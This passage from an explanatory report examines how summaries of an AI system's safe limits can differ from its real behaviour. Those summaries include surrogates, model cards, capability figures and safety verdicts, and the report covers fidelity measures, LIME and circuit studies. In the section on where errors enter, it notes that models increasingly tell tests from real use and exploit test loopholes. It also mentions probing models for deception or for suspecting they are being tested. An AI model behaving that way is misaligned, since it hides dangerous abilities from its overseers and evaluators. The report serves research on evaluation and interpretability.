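# When the summary of an AI system's safe limits differs from the limits themselves

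## Safe regions and the descriptions people act on

The *safe region* of an AI system is the set of inputs, tasks or conditions in which the system behaves acceptably. The edge of that set is the *safety boundary*. People who use, buy or regulate AI systems almost never see either one, and instead act on a *summary*, which is any shorter description of the safe region, such as a rule, a simple model that imitates the system, a document of a few pages, a number or a one-line verdict. If the summary and the region differ, people may use the system where it fails or avoid using it where it would have worked.

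Someone must define what counts as acceptable before mapping a safe region, because the region depends on that definition. Toscano-Duran, Gonzalez-Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Efficient Social Navigation through Explainable Safety Regions*, simulated robots that had to get past one another. They mapped one region for runs without collisions, another for runs without deadlocks, and a combined one for runs with neither. A robot that freezes in a corridor without hitting anything meets the collision standard but not the combined one. Engineers often use a looser, probabilistic definition. Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers*, define a safety region as a set of inputs in which the chance of an unsafe case stays at or below a chosen level.

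The boundary of a safe region is often not where a sensible person would expect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), leading general-purpose systems do well on some difficult tasks but fail at simpler ones, such as counting the objects in an image. Success on a hard task therefore doesn't show that easier tasks are inside the region.

Everyone needs a summary of a system's safe limits, including the developer. Thirty yes-or-no conditions (wet or dry, day or night, loaded or empty) combine into more than a billion cases, and a language model has far more possible inputs than that. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) starts from this difficulty. No one can ask a model every possible question, so people ask a few and generalise from the answers. A complete list would not help most readers much anyway, because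 people can mentally simulate only models with a handful of interacting parts, according to research cited in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). People use a summary to decide about cases that nobody has tried, and they usually were not there for the tests. The summary has to leave out detail to be useful for this, but that becomes a problem when the decision depends on something it left out.

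### Four kinds of summary

A *surrogate* is a simple model built to imitate a complex one so that people can read it. The common method, described in *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021), is to feed a batch of inputs to the complex model, record its outputs, and fit something readable to those pairs, such as a short decision tree, a linear formula or a few if-then rules. *Fidelity* is how closely the surrogate's output matches the complex model's, so a surrogate with perfect fidelity to a model that mistakes unsafe cases for safe ones will repeat every one of those mistakes. A rule can also come directly from test records rather than from a model. Engineers and auditors rely on surrogates and rules to decide under which conditions a system may run unsupervised.

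A *model card* is a document in which a developer describes a model's uses, test results and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a record of one or two pages that gives separate test results for different groups of people and different conditions. It also lists uses outside the model's scope, an idea based on the warning labels on food and toys. A *system card* covers a whole deployed system. *Knowledge Cards* (2026), which proposes a newer format, credits system cards with helping to extend this kind of documentation to deployment risks. Software teams and organisations rely on these cards to decide whether to adopt a model for a particular job.

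A single capability figure is an even shorter description. The best-known is the *time horizon*, from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured in human expert time, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability, such as 50%. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, reports that researchers and investors rely on METR's chart of these figures to judge whether AI progress is speeding up or tapering off. Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope that the line on the chart keeps rising.

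A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or reassess risk. The *verdict* is the short published statement that a model has or has not reached the threshold, or that a risk is low. Thresholds usually appear in a frontier safety framework, a document on how a company plans to manage risk as its models improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Regulators, customers and the company's own managers rely on the verdict to decide whether a model can be released with its existing protections. A yes-or-no verdict fits badly when the tests are inconclusive. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and they released the models with extra safeguards, in effect treating an inconclusive result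 as if the threshold had been reached.

### Where the errors enter

Four things are easy to run together:

1. where the system is in fact safe;
2. what its testers found;
3. what the summary states;
4. what a reader takes the summary to mean.

An invented delivery robot can handle slopes of up to eight degrees on dry pavement, but only three degrees in rain. Its testers try it during a dry month and see no failures below eight degrees. They record the weather in their notes, but in their summary they write only "safe on slopes of up to eight degrees". Relying on the summary, a shop manager sends the robot up a seven-degree hill in the rain with a double load. The testers never tried rain and left the word "dry" out of the summary, and the manager assumed that load made no difference. Each mistake is small and nobody was dishonest, but the robot is now well outside its safe region.

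Rain is a case where testers did not try the right conditions. Current AI models add another difficulty, because they increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. More tests of the same kind would not obviously fix that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that test results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. The gap is not obviously closing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update from METR, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

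Summaries of test results probably lose information most often through omission. *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for automatically writing model and data cards, cites a 2024 analysis by Liang and colleagues of a large number of model cards, which found that the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. A card that omits a limitation may contain no false statements, but its readers cannot tell whether the limitation exists. Averages can also mislead readers even when every number is correct. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper on systems whose reliability varies from task to task, finds that for a given benchmark reliability, a system is less reliable for its users the more uneven its abilities are.

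A model's error rate in use also depends on what users infer about its abilities. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical language models. The first answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. The second answers every arithmetic and multivariable calculus question correctly, but can't do single-variable calculus. The second model is more capable, but a user who sees it handle arithmetic and multivariable calculus will reasonably conclude that it can do mathematics and give it single-variable calculus questions too. That user will end up with a higher error rate than a user of the first model who has learned to rely on it only for arithmetic.

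Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalise by asking survey respondents how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, showing them its answer to a different question, and asking again. They collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task. When mistakes had serious consequences, the largest models could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them, because people became overconfident after little experience with a model. The models date from 2024 and have long been superseded, but the argument about the two imaginary models doesn't depend on them.

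People also carry beliefs about an AI's accuracy from one task to the next. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with a different fixed accuracy for each. For every 10 points higher that participants rated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next, although its accuracy on the first was no guide to its accuracy on the second. Within a task, they revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as fast as Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence) prescribes. Whether they accepted the AI's output depended mainly on how accurate they believed it was. Participants in both studies were reacting to samples of an AI's work, not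 to a written summary, so the numbers may not carry over to cards and verdicts. But people misread written summaries too. METR (2026) has had to explain that a 50% time horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate every shorter task, since some work needs a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating.

A person's understanding of where a system is reliable can also go out of date. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues imagine a doctor who learns over a year that she can trust a 95% accurate system on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a 98% accurate version that errs on elderly patients, but she keeps trusting it with them. In their experiment, players worked with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Halfway through 150 rounds, the researchers swapped in a version that was right 85%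 of the time. When the new version made mistakes in different situations, the teams did worse than they would have with the old one, because players had to relearn where it failed.

It helps to separate three questions: whether the summary matches the system, whether the system is safe, and whether the reader understands the summary. An accurate description doesn't make a dangerous robot safe, a safe robot can have an inaccurate description, and people can misread even an accurate description.

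### Overclaims and underclaims

An *overclaim* is an unsafe case that the summary counts as safe. An *underclaim* is a safe case that the summary puts outside the safe region or leaves out.

Suppose the delivery robot makes 1,000 test trips, of which 950 are safe and 50 are unsafe. Two engineers each write a rule to predict which trips will be safe. For comparison, the last column uses the rule that every trip is safe.

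| | Rule A | Rule B | Every trip is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "safe" labels | 940 | 700 | 950 |
| Overclaims | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| Underclaims | 10 | 250 | 0 |
| Correct "unsafe" labels | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 75% | 95% |

Rule A is much more accurate than Rule B, but Rule B is safer to act on. Rule A misses 30 of the 50 unsafe trips, so anyone who follows it will send the robot out on all 30. Following Rule B avoids all of these trips.

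Accuracy is misleading here because unsafe trips are rare. Declaring every trip safe requires no knowledge of the robot, yet it is only one point less accurate than Rule A. Rule A's 30 overclaims are 3% of the trips it labels safe but 60% of the unsafe trips. A developer could publish only the 3% figure without lying.

Rule B is *conservative*, meaning that its errors are underclaims, at least on these trips. It made no overclaims in this test, but it could make some in the next. As Toscano-Duran and colleagues point out, the region that a classifier labels safe carries no guarantee by itself, and limiting the error rate there takes further statistical work. Rule B also stops the robot from making 250 good trips. Moving from Rule A to Rule B removes 30 overclaims and adds 240 underclaims, so it is worthwhile only if an overclaim does more than 240/30 = 8 times as much harm as an underclaim.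 Rule A might well be the better choice if an unsafe trip means a crushed parcel, but not if it means an injured pedestrian, because the ratio is then far above 8.

To imitate high stakes, Bansal and colleagues paid their players 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and charged them 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. Doing the work without the AI's advice earned nothing. At those rates, Rule A would earn $32.80 over the 1,000 trips and Rule B $28.00, so a four-to-one ratio of penalty to reward is still too low for Rule B, the conservative rule, to earn more.

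When a summary overstates what an AI can safely do, people hand over work that they should have kept or checked. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who believes an AI succeeds 70% of the time when the true figure is 65%. Even this five-point error widens the range of conditions in which using the AI makes the work worse. A worker who underestimates the AI does more by hand, which prevents some harmful delegation but gives up some real gains.

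Underclaims are also harder to discover. An overclaim tends to come to light when something goes wrong, though by then it has done harm. An underclaim can persist indefinitely because people don't run the system outside the limits given in the summary, so they never see it succeed there. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, cautious delegation can likewise prevent the sampling through which workers would have discovered new capabilities. Underclaims can also do serious harm. If a robot stays in its shed instead of delivering someone's insulin, staying there may be more dangerous than making the trip.

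## Fidelity: how closely a simple description matches a model

A surrogate is the easiest kind of summary to check against the thing it summarises. Anyone who can run both the surrogate and the complex model can give them the same inputs and compare the outputs, without knowing which outputs are right. Write f(x) for the model's output on an input x, g(x) for the surrogate's output, and d for a measure of disagreement that runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). Then

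fidelity = 1 − E[ d(f(x), g(x)) ]

where E is the average over a stated distribution of inputs. If both models answer yes or no, fidelity is just the share of inputs on which they agree. If both give probabilities, researchers often use the squared difference for d.

The input distribution matters more than the choice of d. One surrogate can score very differently on different inputs, so a fidelity of 95% is not a property of the surrogate alone, as its length is, though people quote it that way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation task as fully specified only when it defines which queries the explanation must answer, how often each comes up, which explanations are admissible, and how to measure error.

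### How LIME fits a local surrogate

The best-known way of building a surrogate is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced to explain one prediction at a time. Suppose a classifier has decided that a post in an online discussion group is about atheism rather than Christianity, and someone wants to know why. LIME goes through these steps:

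1. Represent the post as a list of words, each either present or absent.
2. Delete words at random to make a large number of altered copies, and record the probability that the classifier gives for each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original post and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. A copy that lacks two words counts for a lot, and one that lacks most of its words counts for little.
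4. Fit a linear formula to the weighted copies using no more than K words, and show the user those words with their coefficients.

LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises L + Ω. L is the weighted sum of the squared differences between f and g over the altered copies, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For text, Ω is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite if it uses more. Finding the exact minimum is intractable, so LIME first picks K words with Lasso (a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero) and then sets their coefficients by least squares. For images, LIME switches patches of similar pixels on and off instead of words.

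Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that labeled 94% of test posts correctly. In the post they explained, the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A surrogate with a handful of words revealed this problem, which could not be seen from the 94% figure. This is a good argument for surrogates, and nothing below refutes it.

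A surrogate may not accurately describe the model's limits. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case in question, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Some behaviour also can't be expressed in the chosen vocabulary. For example, no list of image patches can explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tint is everywhere. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating the surrogate's fidelity on the altered copies and showing users that estimate alongside the explanation.

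The explanation also depends on how "near" is defined in step 3. *Explainers in the Wild* (Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez, 2021) compared LIME-style explanations for 70 photographs with explanations for distorted copies, such as foggy or heavily compressed ones. The explanations could change drastically even though the study kept only pairs for which the classifier gave the same top two answers for both images. Replacing the standard distance with one that models how people perceive distortion cut the average difference between the explanations by more than a third, although the results varied widely between images.

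### Simplicity, fidelity and coverage

A surrogate can be short, faithful and broad in coverage, but usually not all at once. For example, suppose a model predicts a delivery robot's stopping distance in metres as the square of its speed in metres per second, and an engineer wants to replace the model with a straight line.

For speeds from 0 to 2 metres per second, all equally common, the best line is 2v − 2/3, and its typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.3 metres. If the engineer doubles the range to 4 metres per second, the best line becomes 4v − 8/3 and the typical error quadruples to 1.2 metres. The engineer can bring the error back to 0.3 metres by using one line below 2 metres per second and another above, but that doubles the length of the description. With hundreds of inputs instead of one, the number of pieces soon exceeds what anyone can read.

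A fidelity score leaves out the direction of a surrogate's errors. In the example, the model predicts a stopping distance of 16 metres at 4 metres per second and the long line gives 13.3, so a person who trusts the line will leave too little room. In the middle of the range the line errs the other way, giving 5.3 metres where the model gives 4. Squaring the differences removes their sign, so overclaims and underclaims of equal size lower the score equally. Two surrogates with identical fidelity can therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are to use.

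LIME gives up coverage to keep simplicity and fidelity. Its formula has few terms and aims to be right only near one case. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature can matter a great deal there and hardly at all elsewhere. Users don't learn how far from that case the formula holds. Anchors, a later method, fills this gap with rules that state the conditions under which they apply.

### One surrogate, several scores

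Even when fidelity is measured only near a single case, the score depends on the radius chosen. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) follows a common procedure, drawing 50,000 artificial inputs within a chosen radius and computing one error figure for all of them. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) asked what such a figure can hide.

Burger's measure compares the surrogate with a crude reference predictor r. If D(g, f) is the mean squared difference between the surrogate's probabilities and the model's, then

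Target-Model Skill = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f)

with both differences taken over the same inputs. A score of 1 means that the surrogate matches the model exactly, 0 means that it does no better than the reference, and a negative score means that it does worse. The reference in the experiment was about as crude as possible: it always gave the model's average probability. The comparison guards against a cheap success, because on inputs where the model barely changes its output, almost any surrogate will have a small error.

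Burger trained a small neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points. He then picked 50 locations where the network gave the two classes almost equal probability (between 0.49 and 0.51). Around each location, he scattered 3,000 points to fit a simple surrogate (logistic regression) and another 4,500 to evaluate it. He scored the surrogates separately at different distances from the location they were meant to explain.

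| Distance from the case | Share of test points | Squared disagreement | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.795 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.054 | 0.742 |

The surrogates had a respectable overall skill of 0.742, but close to the case they were only modestly better than a constant prediction. At the case itself, their probability differed from the network's by 0.19 on average, so where the network gave 50%, a typical surrogate gave about 31% or 69%. The overall figure is a correct average of the regional figures, weighted by the number of test points in each region, and more than three-quarters of those points were far from the case.

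This gets worse with more inputs. With two inputs, 4.3% of the points fell within 0.3 of the case. With ten inputs and the same random noise, fewer than two in a billion would, so an overall score would contain essentially no information about the region the explanation describes.

Burger chose cases on the decision boundary, where the network's output changes fastest, so the gap is probably smaller for cases well inside one class. But people who need to know a system's limits care most about the boundary.

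His other experiments concern the altered inputs themselves. Using five numerical columns from US census records, he added random noise to real people's data and found that about 73% of the resulting records were physically impossible, mostly because of negative capital gains or losses. If someone has no capital gains or losses, the noise has a 50% chance of making each value negative, so 75% of the altered copies have at least one impossible value. LIME's own sampler, on a different set of columns, produced impossible records only 0.2% of the time, but an anomaly detector still flagged 36% of its records as unusual, compared with 10% of real ones. A surrogate fitted to such records partly describes how the model treats unrealistic inputs.

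Burger also found that two surrogates can match a model about equally well but explain its decision differently. Shuffling the columns of the fitting data changed the most important feature in 16% to 20% of cases, while the disagreement with the model hardly changed (0.0064 to 0.0066). Drawing a fresh sample alone changed the most important feature in 8% of cases.

### Agreement with the model and agreement with the world

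Fidelity doesn't depend on whether the model is right, but for yes-or-no outputs, fidelity and the model's accuracy together limit how often the surrogate can be wrong. If a model is wrong about 5% of trips and a surrogate disagrees with it on 4%, the surrogate's error rate is between 1% (if every disagreement corrects one of the model's mistakes) and 9% (if every disagreement adds a new one).

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured how far apart the two can get. He fitted the best possible linear surrogate g to a neural network f and defined the *linearity score* as

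λ(f) = 1 − E[ (f(x) − g(x))² ] / Var(f(x))

This score has the same form as Target-Model Skill, with the network's average output as the reference. A score near 1 means a linear formula reproduces the network almost completely, and a score near 0 means the formula does no better than that average.

On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the linear surrogate had a fidelity of 0.92 but lost much of the network's accuracy. The network explained 87% of the variation in real costs, and the surrogate explained only 67%. A linear formula fitted directly to the costs explained 78%. The surrogate had the same form as that formula but predicted costs less accurately because it had learned from the network's outputs instead of from the costs. Most of the network's advantage over a linear formula was in the 8% that the surrogate missed.

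The other test used California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the network on homes in the middle 80% by income, then tested it on the bottom and top tenths, which it had never seen. Fidelity was about 0.65 for both the middle group and the top tenth, but fell to 0.289 for the bottom tenth.

Part of that fall may come from the formula, which divides by the variance of the network's predictions. If predicted prices vary less among low-income homes, a surrogate with the same absolute error will get a lower score there. A low score still means the surrogate explains little about why the network prices one of those homes above another, which somebody checking the model for unfair treatment would want to know.

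Fidelity didn't indicate which model predicted real prices more accurately. In the middle group, the network's typical error was 0.519 and the surrogate's was 0.199 larger. For high-income homes, fidelity was the same as in the middle group, but the surrogate's error was smaller than the network's by 0.086. The network had become much worse at pricing expensive homes, while the surrogate, being simpler, had worsened less. For low-income homes, where fidelity fell sharply, the surrogate's error was larger than the network's by 0.128, a smaller gap than in the middle group. Eshbaugh used small networks and only linear surrogates. A more flexible surrogate could follow the network more closely, but it would also copy more of the network's mistakes on expensive homes and be harder to read.

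### Inputs unlike those used for fitting

Eshbaugh's low-income homes are an example of a general problem. Researchers usually check a simple description on situations much like those they used to build it, but people will rely on it in situations where it hasn't been tested.

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) gave *generalization gap* the meaning used here: a simplified model matches the original on familiar inputs but diverges from it on new ones. The researchers trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model had to find the most recent opening bracket that was still unclosed. Its predictions were perfect on familiar nesting patterns, almost perfect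 on new patterns, and right about 75% of the time on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

Researchers often study such a model by simplifying its internal representations and looking at what remains. Friedman and colleagues did this to the part of the network that decides which earlier bracket to look at, and then ran the simplified version as a model in its own right. They tried three simplifications:

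- keeping only the few directions along which the internal vectors vary most (a technique called singular value decomposition);
- replacing each vector with the nearest of a small number of typical ones;
- forcing the network to look at a single earlier bracket instead of spreading its attention.

With four of the original 32 dimensions, the simplified model matched nearly 100% of the original model's predictions on familiar patterns. On new patterns, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were almost all correct. An eight-dimensional version failed on some strings nested 11 or 12 deep that the original got right. The simplified versions seemed to have kept information about whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which was usually enough for familiar strings, but lost the finer information the original used to tell one depth from another.

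Forcing the network to attend to only one bracket produced the opposite error. This version matched the original except on the deepest strings, where it did slightly better. Someone using these simplified models to work out where the original is reliable would underestimate its reliability with the four-dimensional model and overestimate it with the single-bracket model, and tests on familiar strings would not reveal either error.

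Friedman and colleagues repeated this with a four-layer model trained to predict the next character in Java code. Simplified versions agreed with the original less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest where the model had to do something exact, such as copying a name that had appeared earlier. Simplifying one component that seemed to do this copying cut agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. Agreement was not visibly lower on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because human-written code contains many other clues about which bracket comes next.

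Friedman and colleagues thought that fitting the simplification on a wider range of inputs would help in some cases, but that a feature can matter for new inputs and still be too faint in the data to survive simplification. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a related limit mathematically. It splits the loss on unfamiliar inputs into two parts. Refitting the explainer can reduce the part that comes from a mismatch between the explainer and the new inputs, but it cannot remove the part that depends only on the model and those inputs.

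Friedman and colleagues used tiny models and simplified one component at a time. Later work on larger models has mostly looked at *circuits*, which are small subsets of a model's components and connections that are supposed to carry out particular tasks. Researchers test a circuit by replacing the signals from everything else and checking whether the behaviour remains. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) extracted circuits from three language models with up to 8 billion parameters and tried each circuit on a slightly different version of its task. In only 43 of 136 pairs did each circuit work on the other's version. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did.

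One task was to read a list of which object is in which box and say what a given box contains. A circuit found using questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions, where 1 means that it fully matches the model. The same circuit scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth object, although a person would plainly see both sets of questions as the same task.

High scores can also come from lumping mechanisms together. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box questions, the usual method returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. Circuits found on each task separately were almost useless on the other (−0.17 and 0.12), so the mixed circuit's good score didn't mean that the model used one mechanism for both. By contrast, for completing repeated sequences, the circuits carried over in both directions between every pair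 of tasks.

There is evidence that some internal features do generalise. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict from a model's internal state whether its answer would be correct. On unfamiliar inputs, features they had shown to play a causal role in the answer predicted correctness better than features chosen without regard to cause. This is compatible with the gaps above, because a description that only correlates with the model's behaviour on familiar inputs can fail on other inputs, while one that identifies what drives the behaviour is more likely to hold.

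Current scores may not be able to tell those two kinds of description apart. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits to see whether the standard score ranked higher the one that reproduced more of the model's answers on new prompts. Among circuits from four widely used discovery methods, it ranked the worse one higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. They trace part of the problem to the test, which replaces the signals in the rest of the network. This also changes the circuit's inputs, so a circuit can score well by handling the changed inputs well. On one task, in which a model completes a year that must be later than another, the score misranked 4.4% of pairs of deliberately altered circuits when the replacements came from other prompts, and 53.4% when they were zeros. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96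 of the 100 wrong rankings they selected for this check.

Some of that disagreement is expected, since the score compares whole probability distributions and the check counts matching answers. But when the replacements were zeros, the circuit with the better score could be 25 percentage points worse at reproducing the model's answers, which is too large a gap for the difference in measures to explain.

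Researchers increasingly study large models through readable stand-ins, such as *sparse autoencoders*, which re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features that people can label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) considers the case where researchers search such a stand-in for circuits that produce deception and find none. This result shows only that they could find none in the stand-in. The stand-in may have left out the relevant part of the model, and it can also contain features and circuits that don't exist in the original.

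### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

Outside researchers can't inspect the internals of most commercial models, so many study models with public weights and hope the findings carry over. The open model is then a surrogate, although nobody built it to imitate the closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested whether the findings do carry over, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

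They measured two kinds of fidelity on yes-or-no questions about short passages. *Prediction fidelity* is how well one model's confidence in "yes" over "no" predicts the other's, measured as a squared correlation. To measure *attribution fidelity*, they deleted one sentence at a time, recorded how much each model's confidence shifted, and correlated the two models' shifts. Two models with high prediction fidelity but low attribution fidelity reach similar answers from different evidence.

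Across pairs of models, the median prediction fidelity was 0.718 and the median attribution fidelity was 0.451. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered attribution fidelity to 0.168. Prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons across all datasets. Noise doesn't explain the sentence-level result, since repeated measurements on the same model had an agreement of at least 0.913.

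Much of the prediction fidelity arose because most models say yes when the correct answer is yes and no when it is no, so it is too early to conclude that models agree on answers but disagree on reasons. Among questions whose correct answer was yes, prediction fidelity fell to 0.498, against 0.428 for attribution. Among the subset of those questions that both models got right, attribution fidelity was higher, at 0.559 against 0.214 for prediction. Chlenski and colleagues treat this last comparison as a diagnostic because it keeps only a selected part of the data. Still, it suggests that the headline figure made prediction fidelity look better than it was, and that attribution fidelity is not always the lower of the two.

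Internal similarity was also a poor guide. The open models' attention patterns, which record how much weight a model gives to each part of the text, agreed closely with one another (a median of 0.904) but predicted almost nothing about which sentences changed an answer (0.002). An auditor would therefore be wrong to infer from matching attention patterns that the models had the same reasons for their answers.

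Averages also hide the cases in which the method works. The researchers used Qwen 2.5-14B to explain GPT-4o and checked how often Qwen picked out the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o. In the third of questions where a single sentence gave the strongest support for the answer, Qwen did so 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question and 29% for chance. In the other two-thirds, it did so 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its own answer did not help distinguish the two groups. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025), which used cheap models to explain expensive ones, found a more useful filter. The explanations became much more faithful after the researchers dropped the inputs on which the two models gave different answers.

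The closed models in the Meta study are now old. The researchers left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because these don't give outsiders the probabilities that the measurements need. As a result, nobody outside the companies can currently run this check on the models that people most want to understand.

### Written explanations of neurons and features

A sentence in plain English is the most readable surrogate. Researchers have used language models to write thousands of these sentences, each describing what activates some internal part of a network, such as "days of the week" or "words related to comparison". Each description can be tested, because if it is accurate, the part should respond to the things described and to nothing else.

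In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested explanations that GPT-4 had written for 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 from the roughly 0.6% with the best scores. When an explanation implied that a neuron would respond to a phrase, the neuron did so 64% of the time (precision). The explanations accounted for only 50% of the phrases to which the neurons responded (recall). In this report's terms, about a third of what the explanations claimed was overclaim, and their coverage extended to only half of the neurons' real behaviour. The researchers then changed the neurons' activity directly and found little or no sign that the neurons affected the model's answers in the way the explanations described.

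These explanations had earned top scores because the test rarely included text that could expose their errors. GPT-4 read each explanation and guessed how active the neuron would be on ten text excerpts, and the score measured how well its guesses correlated with the neuron's actual activity. Five of the excerpts were ones on which the neuron was most active, and five were random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is false, but the score can reveal this only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in 10,000 contains it, the chance of that is about 1 in 2,000, so the explanation almost always gets a perfect score. To catch the error, a tester has to look specifically for "2001", as Huang and colleagues did by generating examples from the explanation itself.

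The choice of metric can hide errors too. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested whether scores on common metrics drop when someone adds extra labels to the data or removes labels from it. In one image-recognition network, recall never dropped when there were extra labels. When labels were missing, precision dropped in only about half of the cases, and plain accuracy never dropped. Correlation dropped more than 99% of the time for both kinds of change. An evaluation that reports only recall or only precision can therefore miss either overclaims or underclaims entirely.

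More recent methods explain a model's whole internal state at a given moment instead of single neurons. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from the words alone. They scored the explanations by how closely the rebuilt state matched the original. The explanations recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the states. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the explanations pointed to a fixation on the user's supposed native language, which led the team to faulty training data.

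The team also reports that the explanations contain invented details. If a text mentions a dynasty, the explanation may name a king who isn't in the text. The theme is usually right and the detail wrong, so the researchers advise reading for themes and for claims that recur. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the scoring method can't prevent this, because a state can be rebuilt from a sentence that contains a false claim about it. A false clause doesn't lower the score if its wording happens to lead to an accurate reconstruction. Someone could add that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only as far as those words changed the reconstruction.

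Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a more direct test. They edited an explanation of a half-finished poem so that a planned rhyme on "rabbit" became one on "mouse", converted the edit back into a change of internal state, and applied it to the model. The rhyme changed about half the time. This is evidence that, at least in that example, the description captured something that affected the model's output. The reconstruction score alone could not have provided that evidence.

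*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends treating every such description as a hypothesis. Researchers should test it on new examples that it predicts will activate the feature, on near misses that it predicts won't, and on unrelated features, in case it is vague enough to fit those too. This works when someone can check the answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that developers tend to use interpretability tools where nobody can, for example to find out whether a model privately suspects that it is being tested. It proposes practising on similar questions whose answers can be checked. When a model behaves oddly, researchers use the tool to identify a possible cause, then change that part of the prompt to see whether the behaviour stops. A tool that fails there is unlikely to do better on the hard cases. Success carries over only to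 the extent that the causes researchers can test by editing a prompt resemble the ones they want the tool to find.

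## Soundness: whether a rule holds everywhere it claims to

A rule is *sound* if it holds in every case it covers. For a rule of the form "if conditions A hold, the model's output is c", that means

A(x) → f(x) = c, for every possible input x

where f is the model. One exception is enough to make a rule unsound, whereas fidelity is an average and can absorb plenty of them. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 possible trips by the delivery robot into safe and unsafe. A surrogate that agrees with the model on 990 of them has a fidelity of 99%, but the other ten could all be trips that the model rejects and the surrogate passes. A rule that covers only 200 trips and matches the model on all 200 is sound, though it gives no prediction for the remaining 800.

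Soundness, like fidelity, concerns the model and not the world. It also depends on which inputs count as possible, and researchers disagree about that.

### How Anchors finds a rule

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaced LIME's local formula with an if-then rule. When a model judged the sentence "This movie is not bad" to be positive, the rule was that the model almost always judges sentences containing both "not" and "bad" to be positive. If either word is missing, the rule makes no prediction.

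Anchors needs no access to the inside of the model. It looks for a set of conditions A, all true of the case in question, such that

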